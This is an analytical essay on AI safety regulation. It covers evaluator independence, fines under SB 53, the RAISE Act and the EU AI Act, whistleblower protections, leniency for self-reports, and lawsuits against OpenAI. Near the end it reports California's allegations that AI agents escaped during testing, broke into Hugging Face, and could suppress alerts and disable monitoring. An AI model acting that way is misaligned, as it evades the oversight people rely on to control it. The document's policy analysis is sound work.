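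Fear of blame can also push a regulator toward approval when a delay has powerful opponents. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after China, the European Union, Canada and others had done so. But the aircraft was still grounded 18 months later, partly because investigators kept finding new problems. An AI official in the United States has to consider both the government's stated aim of technological dominance and the danger of a catastrophe. It is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger in a given case. A regulator could reduce both by publishing its standard in advance, so that officials can defend a decision by showing that they applied it.

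Reviewers also need people to believe them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI catastrophes. Such ties could plausibly lead an evaluator to exaggerate a risk, just as hope of a contract could lead one to play it down. Using evaluators with different backgrounds and publishing their methods would be better than excluding everyone with a strong view about AI, because many of the people who know how to test it have such views.

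### Placing evaluators inside companies

Evaluators working inside a company could see what a finished report leaves out, such as tests that staff stopped early, results that nobody wrote up and disagreements dropped from the final draft. They could also examine models that the company uses only internally. Several recent proposals would give evaluators this access, but the proposals differ on whom the evaluators would answer to.

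The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators in AI companies, and these evaluators would be much more independent than Boeing's representatives. According to Transformer's comparison of the federal bills, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for evaluators inside laboratories, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that California's proposed Assure Act would use third-party auditors instead. The act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

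Other federal proposals have relied on outside audits. The draft Great American AI Act required third-party audits of frontier developers, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*. Its frontier AI provisions became the FRONTIER Act in July, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts. An auditor who visits occasionally costs less and is less likely to become friends with the staff, but the company has more control over what the auditor sees.

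Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Evaluators could use the wait to run slow tests that a quick release leaves no time for. The wait would also apply to internal use, which rules about public release don't cover. But someone would have to decide whether a model is "much stronger", and unless the evaluators made that judgment themselves, the developer would have a reason to understate its progress.

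Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to see its problems as its staff do. Some psychologists and management scholars have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest this is too pessimistic, since auditors there reported much more honestly when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about a day at a plant on each visit, whereas an embedded evaluator would share an office with the people they check and might hope to work for the company later.

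A regulator could reduce the danger by employing the evaluators itself, rotating them between companies, and barring them from working for a developer for some time after they leave. The evaluators would also need their own computing budget, because if they had to ask the developer for every test, they would soon learn which requests were unwelcome. A separate team should occasionally repeat their work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, because embedded evaluators can learn much more but may not report what they find.

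### Risk officers and internal boards

Outside reviewers can't take part in every decision, so much still depends on the people inside the company. Banks provide some evidence on what makes them effective. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's.

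Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis were less exposed to extreme losses during it, and had fewer bad loans and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score also predicted a lower risk of extreme losses in the following year. Some of this may reflect the banks' culture, because a cautious bank is more likely both to avoid dangerous loans and to give its risk officer a senior job. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that a powerful risk officer merely hinders a successful business.

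How close risk estimators are to the business may matter as much as their seniority. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on a credit rating agency where one team rated complex debt products for clients and another monitored the ratings. The monitoring team was further from the business and its judgments were more accurate. The gap between the two teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades. An AI company could similarly separate the people who estimate risk from those who launch products, and ensure that the estimators' pay doesn't depend on release dates.

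By these standards, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer looks fairly strong, since the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. However, the policy doesn't cover what happens if the two disagree. The officer also interprets the policy and oversees how the company carries it out, so they may judge the results of their own decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks weaker, because it only advises, and some of its members may need the release for their own work.

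A board committee with no part in the launch can more easily resist that pressure, but only if it learns about a dispute in time. Developers could send the risk officer's estimate to the board before the executives decide, along with any dissent. Anthropic's Trust would also be more useful with its own budget, because it could then choose and pay the reviewers instead of only approving them.

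## Penalties, protection for insiders and leniency for self-reports

Even a well-funded reviewer with full access changes little if a developer loses nothing when caught understating a risk. In the earlier model, a developer does better by being honest only if the penalty exceeds V/q, where V is the gain from understating and q is the chance of detection. Lawmakers can raise the penalty or make detection more likely. They can also give a developer that has already understated a risk a reason to correct the estimate.

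### What the laws forbid

California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about their models' catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also may not mislead about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban doesn't cover a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only the larger developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to impose the fine.

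A statement has to be both sincere and reasonable to qualify for the exception. A team that talked itself into a low estimate, or never ran an obvious test, could therefore still break the law. But the state must first show that the statement was materially false or misleading, which is hard with a phrase like "low risk" because experts can often defend several different estimates.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same ban and exception. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York lawmakers had considered maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California lawmakers also cut their maximum from $10 million when they added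 the good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving the Commission "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information, and "incomplete" usefully covers selective reporting. The Act has no separate good-faith exception, but the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest and careful mistake shouldn't lead to a fine.

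### How the fines compare with the gain

In the earlier example, a 100-day delay cost a developer $500 million, or $5 million a day. With a 5% chance of detection, deterring understatement required a $10 billion penalty. The next table shows how much delay each maximum fine would offset at the same chance of detection. The European fine is based on an assumed turnover of $20 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Delay that costs the same |
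|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | $50,000 | 14 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $150,000 | 43 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations before the amendment | $30 million | $1.5 million | 7 hours |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $30 million | 6 days |

The American fines were far too small to deter this developer even before lawmakers cut them. California would have to prove 10,000 separate violations for its fines to reach $10 billion. The European fine is much larger, but it would outweigh a gain of $500 million only if the chance of detection were above 83%.

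These laws can still do some good. An official finding that a developer misled the public could drive away customers and staff and lead to lawsuits, and the resulting losses could be much larger than the fine. A small fine may also deter understatements that gain the developer little, such as leaving out a caveat to make a report look tidier. But when an honest estimate would delay a major release, the American fines alone give a developer almost no reason to provide one.

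A penalty for false statements could also lead developers to say less. In a discussion of this problem under the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one commenter argued that the penalty does more good than harm as long as the law also makes developers say enough about catastrophic risk. I think that's right, but SB 53 requires only "summaries" of risk assessments and their results, and a cautious lawyer could easily keep those vague.

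### Why larger fines wouldn't be enough

Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, studies a company that buys insurance for an AI agent. Reliable models get better terms, so the company may name one in the contract and run a worse one. Chen proves that V/q is the smallest penalty that makes honesty the best choice. If several kinds of company might tell the same lie, the penalty has to deter the kind with the highest V/q.

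The developer that takes the largest penalty to deter may not be the one with the most to gain from lying. Suppose one developer would gain $500 million by falsely reporting a low risk and has a 50% chance of getting caught. A penalty of $1 billion is enough to deter it. Another would gain only $50 million but has a 1% chance of getting caught, so deterring it takes a penalty of $5 billion. The regulator should worry more about the second developer's lie.

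Chen proves that no finite penalty can deter lying when the chance of detection is zero, because the expected penalty is then zero too. The proof concerns companies lying about which model they run, but the same reasoning applies to risk estimates that nobody can check. Chen's remedies are to improve verification, stop accepting the unverifiable claim, or tolerate some lying. AI reviewers could make more use of the second remedy. For example, if they can't check a developer's assurance that its testers tried hard, they can refuse to relax any safeguard based on it.

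Fines are also limited by what a developer owns. If it is worth $100 billion, the threat of losing everything deters an understatement that would gain it $500 million as long as the chance of detection is above 0.5%. But if an honest estimate would force a pause that costs $20 billion, the chance of detection must be above 20%. A developer close to bankruptcy has little to lose and may risk submitting a low estimate. A government may also be reluctant to bankrupt a company that millions of people rely on, and executives will know that. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rule, the fine falls on the company, so the executive who approved a false report might pay nothing.

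Harsh penalties can also discourage testing if bad results trigger them, because a developer can avoid the penalties by not running the tests. A regulator should therefore penalise false statements and missing tests, but not bad results.

### Employees who know

Employees can raise the chance of detection because they see evidence that outsiders don't. Suppose 20 people know that a report leaves out a bad result, and each independently has a 3% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 46%. If the authorities always punished the developer after a tip, the penalty needed to deter a $500 million understatement would fall from $10 billion to about $1.1 billion.

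Real colleagues don't decide independently, because they have the same managers and often own shares that would lose value in a scandal. A developer can also respond by telling fewer people. If only five knew, the chance of a tip would fall to 14%, and fewer people could notice an honest mistake.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The same protection covers reports of a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading risk statement. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to prove it.

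The law also makes it harder to disguise retaliation. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must share these reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with anyone a report accuses.

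The definition of a covered employee suits this problem fairly well, because the people who assess risk are the most likely to know that a report understates it. But it leaves out many others, such as an engineer on another team who sees a dangerous result. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, though perhaps not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The definition also mentions only employees, although developers often hire outside experts to test their models. The special protection doesn't extend to people who go to the press. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general law.

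Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI, even where no specific rule prohibits those dangers. That would suit AI better than a law that protects only reports of violations, because so few binding rules on AI exist.

Nobody outside the state government yet knows how often employees have used SB 53's protections, because individual reports are exempt from public records requests and the Attorney General's annual anonymised summaries don't start until January 2027. Even a good law may produce few reports, since protection doesn't oblige anyone to speak. At Boeing, for example, several representatives knew about serious problems with the 737 MAX and didn't tell the FAA.

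Paying whistleblowers could help regulators detect violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. A similar share of SB 53's maximum fine would be at most $300,000, which might not persuade a senior AI researcher to risk a career and valuable shares. Low fines therefore also limit what a state can offer whistleblowers.

### A smaller penalty for owning up

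The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can reward confession without weakening deterrence. Suppose the fine for understating a risk is $1 billion and the chance of detection is 10%, so the expected fine is $100 million. The regulator offers to charge $99 million to any developer that confesses before being caught. A developer that has already understated a risk will confess, because $99 million is slightly less than the expected fine. But a developer deciding whether to understate still expects to pay about $100 million, so the offer hardly makes understating more attractive.

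The regulator saves effort because it doesn't have to investigate developers that confess. Suppose 100 models are on the market and an investigation always finds the truth. With ten investigations, each developer has a 10% chance of getting caught. If the developers of 30 models confess, the regulator needs only seven investigations to keep the chance at 10% for the rest. A risk-averse developer also benefits from paying $99 million for certain instead of facing a small chance of losing $1 billion.

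For AI, the larger benefit of a confession is that safeguards improve sooner. If a developer confesses in March to a problem that investigators would otherwise have found in December, users and the public get better safeguards nine months earlier. That may justify a somewhat larger penalty discount than Kaplow and Shavell's argument implies. However, a very large discount would do little to deter understatement. If a developer that confessed paid only $10 million, it could understate the risk now and plan to confess later.

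The regulator must also consider what the developer gained before it confessed. Suppose a developer uses a false estimate to avoid the 100-day delay and confesses after 60 days. It has already gained $300 million, so a charge of $99 million would leave it $201 million ahead. For deliberate understatement, the charge must rise with the length of the deception, or the regulator must also confiscate the gain.

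Leniency is also worth little if the normal penalty is small. Under SB 53, a developer with a 5% chance of getting caught has an expected fine of at most $50,000 per violation, so waiving the fine entirely would save it no more than that.

### Reporting mistakes in aviation

American aviation has had a leniency scheme for individuals since 1976. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Dulles airport outside Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same hill after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead.

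Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else involved in aviation can send a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names and adds many of the reports to a public database. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

A pilot who reports also gets some protection if the FAA learns about the violation in another way. The FAA will record the violation but won't impose a fine or suspension, as long as the pilot reported to NASA within ten days and broke the rule inadvertently. The protection doesn't apply to crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, or to anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. These conditions make it hard for pilots to break rules deliberately and avoid punishment by reporting.

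NASA has received about two million reports and uses them to warn airlines and officials about hazards such as confusing procedures. This shows that many people will admit mistakes when it is safe to do so. The number of accidents the system has prevented is harder to measure. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better cockpit warnings and training also contributed, and no experiment like the one in Gujarat has separated the system's effect from theirs. Reporting is voluntary, so an increase in reports might mean more danger or more trust in the system.

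NASA's reporting system suits mistakes that the FAA would almost never discover. When the chance of detection is close to zero, so is the expected fine, and by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning people will confess only if the penalty for confessing is also close to zero. The system imposes no penalty for confessing and gives people some protection in return. A regulator that can't detect most errors in AI risk estimates might have to offer the same terms for honest errors.

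### Correcting an earlier risk estimate

A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that discovers its published estimate was too low. If the developer sent a correction to a neutral body within ten days, it would pay no fine for the original estimate, but it would still have to add any safeguards the new estimate required. The protection would not cover deliberate understatement, and it would end once an outsider found the error or the model caused serious harm. Such a rule should encourage corrections like Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that its classifiers had an eleven-month gap.

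SB 53 only partly protects developers that correct their risk estimates. Its good-faith exception can protect an honest first estimate, and developers may amend their incident reports. But the law doesn't guarantee a smaller fine for correcting a risk estimate. It is also unclear whether a developer breaks the law by leaving an old estimate online after learning that it is wrong. If it does, retesting a model creates a legal risk that the developer could avoid by not retesting. Guaranteed protection for prompt corrections would remove that risk.

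Developers could abuse the guarantee by publishing a low estimate, releasing the model and correcting the estimate a week later. To prevent this, the regulator could require dated logs of every test and deny protection to a developer that already had the bad result when it published.

Reports would be much harder to keep anonymous than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but only a few companies train frontier models, and a useful correction has to identify the model. A company's correction also has to pass through executives who may prefer to wait. A regulator could therefore accept reports from employees as well, and protect the company only if its own correction arrived first. Executives would then have a good reason to hurry, because any of their staff might report the error before they did.

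### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It stood by its narrow reading of the framework and said that indirect tests and the judgment of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, showed that the model couldn't work independently for long periods and so didn't need the safeguards.

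The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and California has not announced a finding or a penalty, so the claim remains an allegation.

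The dispute shows why a safety framework is hard to enforce when the developer wrote it. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and ambiguity can help a developer argue that it acted reasonably. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write them clearly.

California took a broader approach on November 16, 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to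 give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He called OpenAI's response to the break-in "extensive and transparent" and said the company would keep working constructively with the Attorney General (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on the state's allegations.

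California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and OpenAI may not have been required to publish them all. But investigators learned the larger figure only after an outside victim had discovered a break-in and told OpenAI. An understated risk that hasn't yet hurt anyone is much less likely to trigger an investigation.

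The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's $1 million. With two defendants, the total would reach $500 million only after 100,000 violations, which might be possible if the court counted each misled customer separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The penalty would then grow with the gain, but a developer with a 5% chance of losing a $500 million gain has an expected loss of only $25 million. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models could matter more than the financial penalties.

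Other states have also relied on general laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, as Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over alleged harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. In October OpenAI responded to those suits by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. These cases concern everyday chatbot use, not catastrophic risk, but naming an executive as a defendant could give the people who approve risk statements a personal reason to be careful.

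California's complaint may also make other developers less candid. According to Boone, the state cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state has every right to use public evidence, and a company should not escape liability by publishing a report about its failures. But lawyers at other companies will notice that OpenAI's disclosures were used against it, and they may advise their clients to publish less unless prompt and voluntary reports receive some protection.
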